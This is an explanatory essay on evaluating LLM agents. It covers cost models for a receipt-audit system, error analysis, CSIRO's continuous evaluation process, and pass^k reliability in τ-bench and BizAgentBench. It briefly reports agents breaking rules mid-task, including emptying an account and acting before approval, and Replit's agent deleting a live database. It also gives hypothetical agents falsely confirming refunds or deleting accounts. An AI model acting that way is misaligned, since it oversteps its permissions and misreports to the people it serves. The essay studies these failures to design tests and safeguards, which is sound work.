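OpenAI acknowledges that these inputs are guesses. Fear of being wrong is a poor reason to avoid such estimates, because they can be revised once there is better information. The model leaves out the cost of developing and maintaining the software. It also uses an average loss for every missed audit, which is reasonable for small expense claims but not for a system where one mistake could be ruinous.

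### Twenty receipts

OpenAI tested the first version on 20 receipts, 8 of which needed an audit. By OpenAI's count, the system missed 2 of those 8 and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 12, so it was right on 16 of 20, or 80%. That figure can't go into the cost model, because 40% of the test receipts needed an audit and only 5% of the company's receipts do. The team has to calculate the two error rates separately, then apply the rate of missed audits to the receipts that need one and the rate of false flags to the rest.

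Missing 2 in 8 is a rate of 25%. Over a year that means 12,500 missed audits, which OpenAI says would lose $375,000. OpenAI puts the cost of unnecessary audits at $475,000, which appears to be a mistake. Two errors in 12 is a rate of 16.7%, or about 158,000 receipts, which would cost $317,000 to audit. The higher figure requires a rate of 25%, so perhaps somebody divided by 8 instead of 12. With the lower figure, the first version would cost about $777,000 a year in total, roughly twice as much as the accountants.

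The small sample matters more than this slip. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% range of about 7% to 59% for the true miss rate, so the annual loss from missed audits could be anywhere from $107,000 to $886,000. The accountants' misses cost $45,000, so eight receipts are enough to suggest that the first version misses more than they do, but not enough to tell whether it misses about twice or twenty times as many. Even this range assumes that the test receipts are a random sample of those that need an audit, and OpenAI says that receipts with a handwritten X are overrepresented.

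Later, OpenAI says the first version made only one error of each kind, and estimates that it would cost $63,000 a year more than the existing process. The arithmetic is right this time, since those error rates give a total of $443,000. OpenAI doesn't explain why the error counts changed. They may come from different runs, since the models give slightly different answers each time. One more or one fewer mistake of each kind changes the estimate by $333,000 a year.

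### Why merchant names could wait

The first version got the merchant's name wrong 85% of the time, its worst score. Most of these errors were differences in capitalization, or "Shell Gasoline" where the experts had "Shell Oil #2144". A team that started with its lowest score would fix this first, and OpenAI thinks it would have been easy to improve.

OpenAI instead traced the system's wrong audit decisions back to their causes. None of the causes involved the merchant's name, so in the cost model a perfect score for names would save nothing. The system missed about half of the handwritten Xs, and about half of those misses let a receipt skip an audit it needed. If 1% of receipts have an X, that means 2,500 missed audits a year, at a cost of $75,000. Misread prices made the sums appear wrong on up to 20% of receipts, and auditing all of those could cost almost $400,000.

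Leaving the names alone for now seems right, though the evidence is thin. OpenAI calls the name errors "completely uncorrelated" with the audit decision, but a handful of wrong decisions is too few to rule out an occasional effect. The accountants mentioned the merchant when they explained how they decide, and a name can help show whether a purchase was for travel. The names would also matter if the company later used the records to find duplicate claims. A grader that ignored capitalization would give a more useful score than the current 85% error rate.

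### After the prompt changed

Both wrong decisions that OpenAI examined came from the audit model. It flagged the snow broom, which the experts considered a travel expense. It also recognised that some tools from a home-improvement shop were unrelated to travel, but concluded that they didn't need an audit.

OpenAI rewrote the audit prompt to explain that a driver might need engine oil on a business trip, the same reasoning that applies to the snow broom. It also added an instruction to add up the items and repeated, partly in capitals, that expenses unrelated to travel must go to audit. Finally, it included three worked examples from a separate set of receipts.

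On the second run, the system again got two decisions wrong, but different ones. The extraction model missed a handwritten X that was the only reason to audit one receipt. On another receipt, it left out a $0.35 debit-card fee. The audit model, which now did the sum it had skipped on the Walmart receipt, correctly found that the record didn't add up, and so wrongly sent the receipt to audit.

The new prompt fixed both of the audit model's mistakes, but there was again one missed audit and one unnecessary one, so the estimated cost was still $443,000. The final decisions alone therefore don't show the improvement. The prompt also made the audit model strict enough to expose errors in extraction, which the team should work on next.

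OpenAI then tried a cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, in both stages. It got one decision wrong, the snow broom again. OpenAI says the model was correct "twice as often" as the system before the prompt changes, which must mean it made half as many mistakes, since the system had already been right on 18 of 20. At 0.3 cents per receipt and with no missed audits, the cost model gives a total of $261,000, a saving of $119,000 a year.

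OpenAI doesn't quite believe this figure, because the true miss rate is bound to be above zero. Its caution is justified, because the saving would disappear at a miss rate of about 8.5%, and a system with that rate would still process eight receipts without a miss about half the time. Another problem is that OpenAI had rewritten the prompt to fix mistakes on these same 20 receipts. For this reason, Rehan withheld some of his tests from the prompt-editing agent. The receipt team would need to test the system on a new batch of receipts before letting the accountants stop checking.

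### The same method in 2026

These models date from 2025, and OpenAI chose o4-mini over the more capable o3 so that there would be mistakes to show. The error rates therefore can't be used to predict how a current model would perform. Running the example today will require adapting it. A *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, and OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. OpenAI also scheduled Evals, the product that runs the graders, to close on 30 November 2026.

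OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that keeps the tests in a file alongside the application's code. In its instructions for the move, OpenAI (2026) warns that similarity scores may differ between the two systems and advises teams to check any grader they recreate. The grader for merchant names uses such a score, so a drop from 85% wrong to 60% wrong might come only from the change of tools. The receipts and the experts' corrections can be reused with any model or tool.

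OpenAI has since followed much the same order with real customers. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts tax returns for a network of more than 30 American accounting firms. Accountants correct the drafts before filing, as they would have to anyway, and the software records the original draft, their changes and the filed return.

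A correction may reflect a system mistake, an accountant's preference for another way of entering something, or a value from last year's return. The team therefore groups similar corrections, and people review the groups before any becomes a test. For example, if accountants keep filling in the number of days a property was let, the missing field becomes a test with sample documents and expected answers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then looks for the cause, changes the code, runs the new test and the older regression tests, and proposes the change to an engineer.

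The system handled 7,000 returns in the 2026 tax season. At launch, it filled in at least 75% of the fields correctly on only a quarter of returns. Six weeks later, it did so on 86%, even though it was taking on more complicated returns. Srinivasan and colleagues, who work for the companies that built the system, estimate that it saves accountants about a third of their preparation time. They have no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tests. Because they compare the drafts with the filed returns, an error that the accountant also overlooked counts as correct.

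OpenAI also recommends starting with a working version when building agents. *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) describes an agent that analyses a fictional takeover target, whose board claims $43.0 million in annual recurring revenue while its finance department counts $36.9 million. The developer runs the agent five times, collects comments from people and from a model, and only then turns the comments into tests. Agents need more kinds of test than the receipt system. In another example from May 2026, OpenAI adds checks on whether the agent used the right tools, passed work to the right specialist and paused for review when the risk was high.

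*A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, recommends a simpler way to relate costs to results, which is to divide the full cost of the work by the number of tasks that met the required standard. The full cost includes employees' time, human review, retries and rework. Friar doesn't mention the damage done by mistakes that nobody notices, and counting that damage changes the answer in the receipt example.

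If the company counts only processing and audits, the accountants cost 34 cents per correct decision. The version of the AI system with one error of each kind costs 28 cents, so it looks better. Once the company includes the $30 losses from missed audits, the accountants cost 39 cents and the AI system 48. Friar also suggests sorting results by whether they are ready to use, need correction or need a person to finish them. The company would probably count a missed audit as ready to use, because nobody would know it needed correcting.

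## The objection that failures cannot be foreseen, and CSIRO's continuous evaluation

OpenAI's receipt team built a rough system before it wrote any tests, mainly to get drafts for the accountants to correct. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evals to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, have a more basic reason for waiting. In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no" to whether a team should write its tests before the features.

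Husain and Shankar argue that ordinary software fails in predictable ways, while a language model can go wrong in more ways than any team could list. Tests written from imagination will therefore miss most of the errors the system actually makes. Such tests also waste effort, because the team gets stuck deciding what to measure and then works on scores that do not affect the quality of the product. Husain and Shankar prefer to read what the system did, find its actual errors, and write tests for the ones that are worth the effort.

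They make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like. For example, if the agent must never mention competitors, the team can write a test for that early.

The objection that failures cannot be foreseen is only partly right, because a test can describe the result a team wants without describing how the agent might fail to produce it. The kettle task's check of the refunds table would catch a double refund, a refund on the wrong order and a false claim of success, even if nobody had foreseen them. It is much harder to foresee what customers will ask for and which qualities of an answer will matter.

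Husain and Shankar base their advice on experience with clients and students, not on an experiment, and they sell a course on the subject. In *AI Evals*, a longer guide that gives the same answer, they warn that their advice is opinion about what works in most cases. They do not oppose testing, and report spending 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation.

### How error analysis works

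In error analysis, somebody reads transcripts of real runs and sorts the failures before the team decides what to test. Husain and Shankar suggest collecting about 100 transcripts that cover different users and kinds of request. One person who knows the subject, such as a support manager, reads at least the first 30 without suggestions from a model, which could bias their judgement. The reader writes free-form notes on anything wrong from the user's point of view, including problems that aren't the model's fault, and can leave finding the causes until later.

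The reader normally records only the first mistake, because early mistakes cause later ones. For example, if the refund agent opens the toaster order instead of the kettle order, quotes the wrong price, and refuses the refund because the toaster arrived seventy days ago, the reader records only that the agent opened the wrong order.

After the reader has read the first 30 transcripts, a model can search the rest for similar cases, and the reader accepts or rejects each one. The reader then groups the notes and counts how many are in each group. The reader stops reading when new transcripts no longer show new kinds of failure or change the groups.

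Suppose the shop's support manager reads 100 transcripts and finds a problem in 36 of them.

| First thing that went wrong | Transcripts | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Left the delivery charge out of the refund | 13 | Adds the missing rule to the prompt, then looks again |
| Said the refund had gone through before the payment tool confirmed it | 9 | Writes a code grader that compares the message with the refunds table |
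| Asked for a postcode the customer had already given | 7 | Edits the prompt, then looks again |
| Passed the case to a person without explaining it | 4 | Waits to see whether it persists |
| Three unrelated problems | 1 each | Reads each one closely |

The largest group doesn't get a grader straight away, because the agent broke a rule that nobody had told it about, and Husain and Shankar advise fixing the prompt first in such cases. The false confirmations are worth a grader because a short piece of code can catch them. Grading the four awkward handovers would take a model, since it means judging whether the agent explained the case well. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples for each failure that a model grades, which is a lot of work for so few failures.

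The counts are a poor guide to severity. If one of the three unrelated problems was a refund to someone who had failed the identity check, that problem matters more than seven repeated questions about a postcode. The counts also aren't failure rates unless the manager picked the transcripts at random. A pool chosen for variety contains too many unusual requests, just as OpenAI's test set contained too many receipts with a handwritten X.

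One real example in the guide is Nurture Boss, an assistant for letting apartments, where a review of its conversations revealed problems with conversation flow, handovers to people and rescheduling. Someone could have listed rescheduling as a risk on the first day, but it would have been harder to guess that it belonged near the top.

### Criteria that change during grading

Reading outputs first may also be necessary because people don't fully know what they want until they see some. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and picks the graders that best match those marks. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to find and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. The participants had up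 to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether to allow it. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for the way grading outputs changes the criteria people need to grade them. They doubt that a longer session would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the particular outputs people saw.

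The same study contains some evidence for writing criteria early. EvalGen proposed its criteria from the prompt, and eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the proposals matched what they wanted. They typically deleted a few and added one or two. For this simple task, a list written in advance covered most of what people cared about, and reading the outputs improved it. The study was small and did not examine the tests in real use.

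Changing a criterion does not always improve it. The participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model. A support manager who has read fifty transcripts in which the agent skips the postcode check might stop noting the omission. A requirement written beforehand gives the manager something to check the transcripts against.

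A later study supports part of the finding. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave a tool for scoring things like essays and job applications to 12 people who had used model graders at work. Most discovered their criteria gradually instead of starting with a full rubric. Shankar worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent.

A larger study by another group makes the evidence less clear. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and repeated one idea without telling them. The average rating of that idea rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings were so inconsistent that only a change of more than about 4.4 points clearly reflected a change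 of mind. The weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity hardly changed.

Despite the paper's title, this looks more like noise than drift. The team should rewrite its graders if experience changes people's criteria, but if the same person gives different marks on different days, the team should collect more than one mark before it changes anything.

### What a team can test before anything fails

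Husain and Shankar's exception for known constraints covers more than their example suggests. The shop has its whole refund policy before the agent exists, so developers know in advance that the agent shouldn't pay refunds to strangers.

Writing such tests also reveals disagreements about what the team is building, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for starting early. Arize's *What Is Evaluation-Driven Development?* attributes most of the practice's value to this step. Lenny's Newsletter's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, a summary of Husain and Shankar's 2025 podcast interview, similarly compares good evals to living product requirements documents, although the pair want error analysis to come first. A team building its first version needs at least some of its requirements before that analysis.

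The case for waiting is weakest when the agent can do something irreversible. Suppose a support agent permanently deletes the wrong account in one conversation in 1,000. A manager who reads a random sample of 100 transcripts has a 90% chance of seeing no such case (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If the shop handles 1,000 conversations a day, the agent will wrongly delete about one account a day.

Ordinary tests written in advance might miss this too, because a failure that rare would usually not appear in 40 typical tasks. The team has to test the dangerous situation deliberately, for instance with a customer who has two accounts and wants to close one. It should also stop the agent from deleting accounts without approval, because a test only detects the mistake. In *How to Escape the Eval Cold Start Problem*, even Sunny Bakhda, who wants teams to release early, recommends spending caps and blocks on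 destructive actions from the start, because a missed catastrophe does far more harm than a false alarm.

### Getting transcripts before release

Bakhda describes a circular problem with error analysis. A team needs good tests before it can release an agent, but good tests need carefully chosen examples, and the best examples come from real use, which requires a release. Bakhda, whose employer HoneyHive sells software for monitoring agents, proposes releasing as soon as the monitoring is good enough to learn safely. That may suit an agent that summarises meetings, but a shop whose agent can move money would want other sources of transcripts first.

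Many companies release agents internally first, where mistakes do less harm and someone is around to notice them. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, who reported this practice, and surveyed people working on 86 agents in pilot or full use. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents. They are unusual customers, though, because they know the product and few will try to get a refund they aren't owed.

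Simulated users can fill some of the gaps. Husain and Shankar find that a model writes repetitive test questions when simply asked for them, so they first choose the ways requests will vary. For the refund agent, these might be the reason for the refund, the customer's mood and whether the order details are correct. A person writes 20 combinations by hand, a model adds more, and the model then separately turns each combination into a message. The team runs these messages through the whole system and reads the transcripts. The method cannot show how common a failure will be, and Husain and Shankar distrust it in fields such as law and medicine, where generated cases often miss important details.

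Records of human work are probably the best source of test cases when a company has them. Arize suggests using support transcripts and search logs, or writing 20 to 30 cases by hand if there are no records. Support transcripts contain real requests in customers' own words and often show how an experienced employee resolved them. They don't show how an agent will fail, so the team still has to run the agent on those requests.

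A few known failures can also help a team find others. *ProbeAgent* (2026) presents an automated system that turns an explanation of why an agent failed into new runnable tests for further failures with the same cause. A team could use a similar system to find failures related to those seen in a short staff trial.

### The process model from CSIRO

Boming Xia, Qinghua Lu and colleagues work mostly at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They share Husain and Shankar's doubts about fixed tests but conclude, in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (2024), that a team should plan its tests before release and keep changing them for as long as the agent runs.

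CSIRO's researchers say that test-driven development relies on fixed requirements, marks each test pass or fail, and ends at release. Their method allows for changing requirements, scores several qualities at once, and uses feedback from live monitoring, people and models. The contrast is a little unfair, because programmers keep using regression tests after release. But they run those tests when the code changes, and an agent can start failing without a code change because its users or its sources of information have changed.

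Xia and colleagues based the method on a review of 134 academic sources and 27 tools, frameworks and platforms, most of which they found in a June 2024 search.

| What the source does | Academic sources (134) | Tools, frameworks and platforms (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates only before release | 125 (93%) | 12 (44%) |
| Evaluates continuously | 6 (4%) | 11 (41%) |
| Goes beyond fixed test cases | 3 (2%) | 5 (19%) |
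| Uses the results to improve the agent | 39 (29%) | 22 (81%) |
| Grades without people | 118 (88%) | 12 (44%) |

The academic column shows little about how companies work. Researchers who publish a benchmark usually have no live product to monitor, so they naturally stop before release. Pan and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in grading, with 74% of deployed agents relying mainly on human evaluation. Xia and colleagues also criticise the academic sources for relying on overall scores and testing the model instead of the whole agent. The counts behind these two criticisms are identical in every category, so the criticisms may be one finding, or somebody may have copied the numbers by mistake.

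The process has four steps, which Xia and colleagues tried out on an assistant for Australian tax professionals.

1. **Plan.** The team starts from the users' goals, the legal and ethical rules, and an initial design of the agent, then ranks the risks. For the tax assistant, these included misleading advice and the leaking of personal financial data.
2. **Write the test cases.** These come from public benchmarks, documents and experts, with generated cases where real ones are scarce. Tax professionals and representatives of the Australian Taxation Office helped with this step, and there was enough real data to do without generated cases.
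3. **Evaluate before and after release.** The team checks the final answers and also the intermediate results, such as the agent's plan and the documents it retrieved.
4. **Improve.** The running agent can make small adjustments, such as trying another tool after repeated errors, while engineers make larger changes between versions.

The intermediate results in the third step address the practical problem of finding what caused a failure. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners and found that teams often collected evaluation data but couldn't use it to improve the product, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document retrieval or the model was at fault. Error analysis alone doesn't solve this, because it postpones the search for causes.

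Xia and colleagues also propose a reference architecture, a general plan of the software the process needs, with three layers. The supply chain layer covers design, data, the choice of model and testing before release. This layer includes a store of test cases, earlier results and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. The agent layer contains the parts that plan, act, remember and enforce limits. The operation layer monitors the live agent and evaluates what it does.

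The operation layer uses results from live use to change the tests. When monitoring flags an unusual run, an automated grader evaluates it and sends uncertain or risky cases to a person. Xia and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant whose diagnoses conflict with official guidelines when patients write in languages that are rare in its training data. An expert would review these cases, and the team could then add tests in those languages for the next version to pass.

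Letting the agent adjust itself is riskier, because a live agent that changes its own prompts or choice of tools is no longer quite the agent that passed the tests. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that too many adjustments could make it unstable. A shop could reduce the risk by running its regression tests before each change takes effect.

### From a production record to a test

The architecture does not specify how to turn a record of a failure into a repeatable test. *Chronicle* (2026) explains why running the agent again is not enough. The model may answer differently, the database has changed since, and a retry can alter the number of steps.

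The remedy in *Chronicle* is to replay most of the incident from the record and run new code only at chosen points. Suppose the refund agent paid $640 because the software did not enforce the $100 limit. The test would replay the customer's messages and the model's decision as recorded, then run the new code to see whether it blocks the payment. On six recorded failures, a small sample, such tests caught every faulty version and accepted every fix. The method best suits errors in the software around the model. If the fix is a new prompt, the model has to run again, and its answers will vary.

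A record shows what the agent did, which may not be what it should have done. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined this problem in ordinary programs by inserting faults into 145 past code changes and having language models write tests for the results, with no human check. The tests treated between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults as correct behaviour, so an engineer who later fixed one of those faults would see a test fail. An agent team would make the same mistake if it copied a recorded refund into a test without checking whether the amount was right.

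Graders need maintenance too. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it "judge drift" when a model grader's scores stop matching people's standards, which can happen even if the grader stays the same, because the cases have changed. Husain and Shankar suggest reading at least 100 fresh transcripts in each review, typically every two to four weeks. They would also retire tests that always pass, starting with the expensive ones. Anthropic, by contrast, says a regression suite should pass almost every time. The disagreement is mostly about cost, so a database check that takes a second is worth keeping even if it hasn't failed for a year.

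### How far the CSIRO model settles the dispute

Xia and colleagues evaluated their process in two ways. In the tax project, they were involved mainly before release, so they tested the assistant offline and in a simulated pilot. They report fixing redundant searches and irrelevant citations, but give no before-and-after scores and no comparison with another method. They also compared the process with published posts by practitioners, including staff at Microsoft and the start-up Cognition, and found that it matched the practices described there. This shows that other teams work in a similar way, but not that the process makes agents better.

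The researchers compared the architecture with two earlier designs that it builds on, and argued that it satisfies each quality in ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality. Nobody built the full architecture and measured how it performed, so the use of live results to change the agent and its tests, which is where the model differs most from test-driven development, remains untested. The tax project stopped at the same point as the 125 academic sources.

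The model therefore can't show whether Husain and Shankar are wrong to wait, but it does show that the two sides agree about most of an agent's lifecycle. Both would collect failures from real use and revise the tests continually. They differ mainly over how much to write before the first transcripts arrive. Husain and Shankar accept early tests for known constraints, and Xia and colleagues put the most serious risks first when they plan. For a refund agent, either approach could produce early tests for the identity check and the $100 limit. The shop would learn how to judge handovers by reading some that went badly.

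## What a test suite can show about reliability: τ-bench and BizBench

An agent that passes every test of its identity check and its $100 limit can still get the next refund wrong. A good score's value as evidence of reliability depends partly on how often the team ran the tests and partly on what the graders checked. Two public benchmarks of support agents, τ-bench and BizAgentBench (BizBench), provide evidence on both.

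### How τ-bench tests a support agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a written policy on cancellations, returns and exchanges. The tools enforce some of the policy, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to follow the rest by itself. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions that the agent can't see.

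One of these customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so she must choose whichever saves her more money, but her instructions are to find out both amounts. The agent passes if its messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, and the return of the bottle is the only change to the database. Yao and colleagues wrote every task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database. They ran each shop task at least 40 times to find ambiguous instructions.

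This check is quick, and it accepts any conversation that leaves the database in the correct state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore miss policy violations. For example, the policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step still passes because the database ends up the same.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o, the best model in the first round of tests, completed 61% of the shop's 115 tasks and 35% of the airline's 50. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from its instructions, its airline score fell by 22 points but its shop score fell by only four. It was probably completing most of the shop tasks by common sense, so a good shop score was weak evidence that it could follow rules. Any team can repeat this experiment on its own suite. If the score barely changes without the policy, the suite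 needs more tasks that an agent can't complete by common sense alone.

Those scores are now out of date. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers have tools of their own, so the agent has to guide the customer's actions as well as take its own. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on those tasks.

The current version is Sierra's *τ³-Bench*. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, corrected the older tasks after outsiders found wrong answers and ambiguities in them, and added a much harder set of banking tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads the bank's rules across 698 documents and leaves most of the tools off the agent's list, so the agent can use them only after finding them in a document. Some rules affect the order of the work. For example, the bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit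 limit while the customer has a pending dispute, so an agent that handles a dispute and a credit-limit request in the order the customer made them may fail.

In March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of the bank's 97 tasks. Even when the researchers supplied the right documents, the best score was only 39.7%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores differ by less than one point, which is about the value of one task, so the order of the models means very little.

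### Succeeding every time

All these scores are averages, which can hide how consistent an agent is. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, which counts only success in all k trials, to set beside the older pass@k, for which one success is enough. To estimate them, a team runs each task n times and counts c successes. For that task:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

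Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The team then averages the results over all tasks.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in three of five trials of the kettle task. Five trials make ten pairs. Three of the pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%, and nine contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the 60% success rate would give 36%, which is too high because it allows a successful trial to be paired with itself.

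An agent's chance of succeeding every time falls quickly as the number of attempts grows. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of three successes in a row, but only a 6% chance of ten.

Agents with the same average success rate can also differ in pass^4. If an agent has a 70% chance on every task, its pass^4 is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If another has a 90% chance on half the tasks and 50% on the others, its average is still 70%, but its pass^4 is (0.9⁴ + 0.5⁴) / 2, or 36%. The uneven agent is easier to use, because the team can give it the work it does well and send the rest to people.

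GPT-4o was uneven in this way. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%, whereas a model with a 61% chance on every task would score only 2%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticise reporting a single score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because it ignores consistency and several other qualities. In a policy submission from Princeton University, they report tests of 14 leading models in which agents behaved inconsistently between runs and failed when the input changed slightly, even without an attacker.

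Pass@k is the better measure when one success is enough, as it is for someone trying to break into a computer. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Commission. In the cybersecurity half, testers gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking puzzles. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the puzzles, and the other did so for 57%. A tester who tried each puzzle once would have wrongly concluded that the models could not solve many of them.

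### Rules broken along the way

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap in τ-bench's database check. It adapts a payments company's real procedures into 50 tasks, with 789 documents and 601 tools. Some documents are out of date or cover a different product, so the agent has to work out which rules apply. A simulated customer supplies private details and approvals when the agent asks.

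Code checks whether the agent reached the customer's goal, obeyed the rules along the way, and left protected records alone. A run counts as a strict success only if it passes all these checks, but the agent may take any valid route. Zhao and colleagues tested the checks by running a correct solution to every task. They also ran deliberately faulty solutions, including one that breaks a rule and then repairs the damage, to make sure the checks rejected them.

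In one task, the customer has $60 in an account and must keep at least $20 there at all times. He owes his accountants $60 immediately and $40 two minutes later. One agent paid the $60 at once, which emptied the account. A refund of $18.66 and a correction of $50 then arrived, the agent paid the $40, and the account ended with $28.66. A check of the final result would pass this run, because the accountants had been paid and the balance was above the minimum. The history shows that the account had been empty, which broke the rule.

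The table converts some of the percentages in the paper into numbers of runs.

| Model | Runs | Reached the goal | Reached the goal but broke a rule | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 50 | 32 | 0 | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 150 | 97 | 5 | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 150 | 70 | 5 | 43.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 150 | 72 | 7 | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 150 | 63 | 14 | 32.7% |

Of the 129 runs in which the two strongest models reached the goal, only 5 failed the extra checks. For Qwen3.8-27B, 14 of 63 failed, or more than one in five. A team that checks only final results will therefore tend to overrate weaker models, which is a problem when deciding whether a cheap model is good enough.

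Some violations did no harm. In eight of Qwen's 14 runs, the agent tried to carry out a transaction before the customer had approved it, and a permission check in the software blocked it. A similar check on the minimum balance would have stopped the payment that emptied the account.

The models were also inconsistent. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three runs (pass^3) on only 40% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash had the same average, but their pass^3 scores were 26% and 22%, a difference of two tasks that may be due to chance.

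The benchmark also cannot show which of the top two models is better. Claude Opus 5 was run only once per task, and with 50 runs, the 95% range around a score of 64% is roughly 50% to 76%.

The harness can affect these scores too. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made an average of 191 tool calls per run, compared with 112 in the reference solutions. Zhao and colleagues calculate that stopping each run at twice the reference number would have cut the model's strict success rate from 43.3% to 26.7%. A company that limits tool calls to save money should therefore test its agent with the same limit.

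### What fifty clean trials prove

Suppose a better agent passes all 50 tasks. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the team sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 trials, p is 5.8%, so an agent that fails 5.8% of customers still has a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 50. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the team needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 trials, without a failure. If it plans to allow one failure, it needs about 4,700.

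These trials also have to resemble a random sample of what customers will ask. Running 50 tasks 60 times each gives 3,000 trials but covers only 50 situations. If one customer in a hundred asks for something outside the suite, and the agent always gets it wrong, repeating the same tasks won't reveal the problem.

A perfect score therefore puts only a loose limit on how often the agent will fail. The other precautions limit what a failure can cost. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day and its agent gets 5.8% of them wrong. If the payment system allows one refund of up to $100 per request, they can cost at most $5,800 a day. Without that restriction, a single mistaken refund could cost more than $5,800.

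Permissions can also rule out some failures, because an agent without permission to delete accounts can't delete the wrong one. A sandbox keeps the agent's early mistakes away from live data, and human override lets someone stop the agent after a few bad refunds, before it issues dozens more. Override helps less when a single mistake does serious damage, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in 2025.

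Fraud makes these limits matter more. The calculation assumes that difficult requests arrive at random, but a fraudster who finds a message that gets an undeserved refund will send it again.

### Customers who are too helpful

Both benchmarks use models to play customers. Shi and colleagues had two people check 194 of the bank conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could stop a competent agent from succeeding. Simulators that follow their instructions may still behave quite differently from real customers.

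In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, gave complete information earlier, and tended to change course quietly instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that inflates the agent's success rate. *UserProxyBench* (2026) includes a simulated phone customer who volunteers his name at the start of the conversation, so the test would not catch an agent that forgot to ask for it.

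BizAgentBench gives some idea of how much early information can matter. When Zhao and colleagues put everything the customer knew into the opening request, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's strict success rose from 43.3% to 70.0%. Supplying the right company documents raised it only to 50.0%. A talkative simulator would probably have a smaller effect than the full opening request, because it wouldn't reveal everything at once.

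Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers can both overstate and understate an agent's success with people. They asked people to try 18 shop tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 31% of the people in the United States. Part of this difference is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and the agent may have failed all five runs of some tasks through bad luck.

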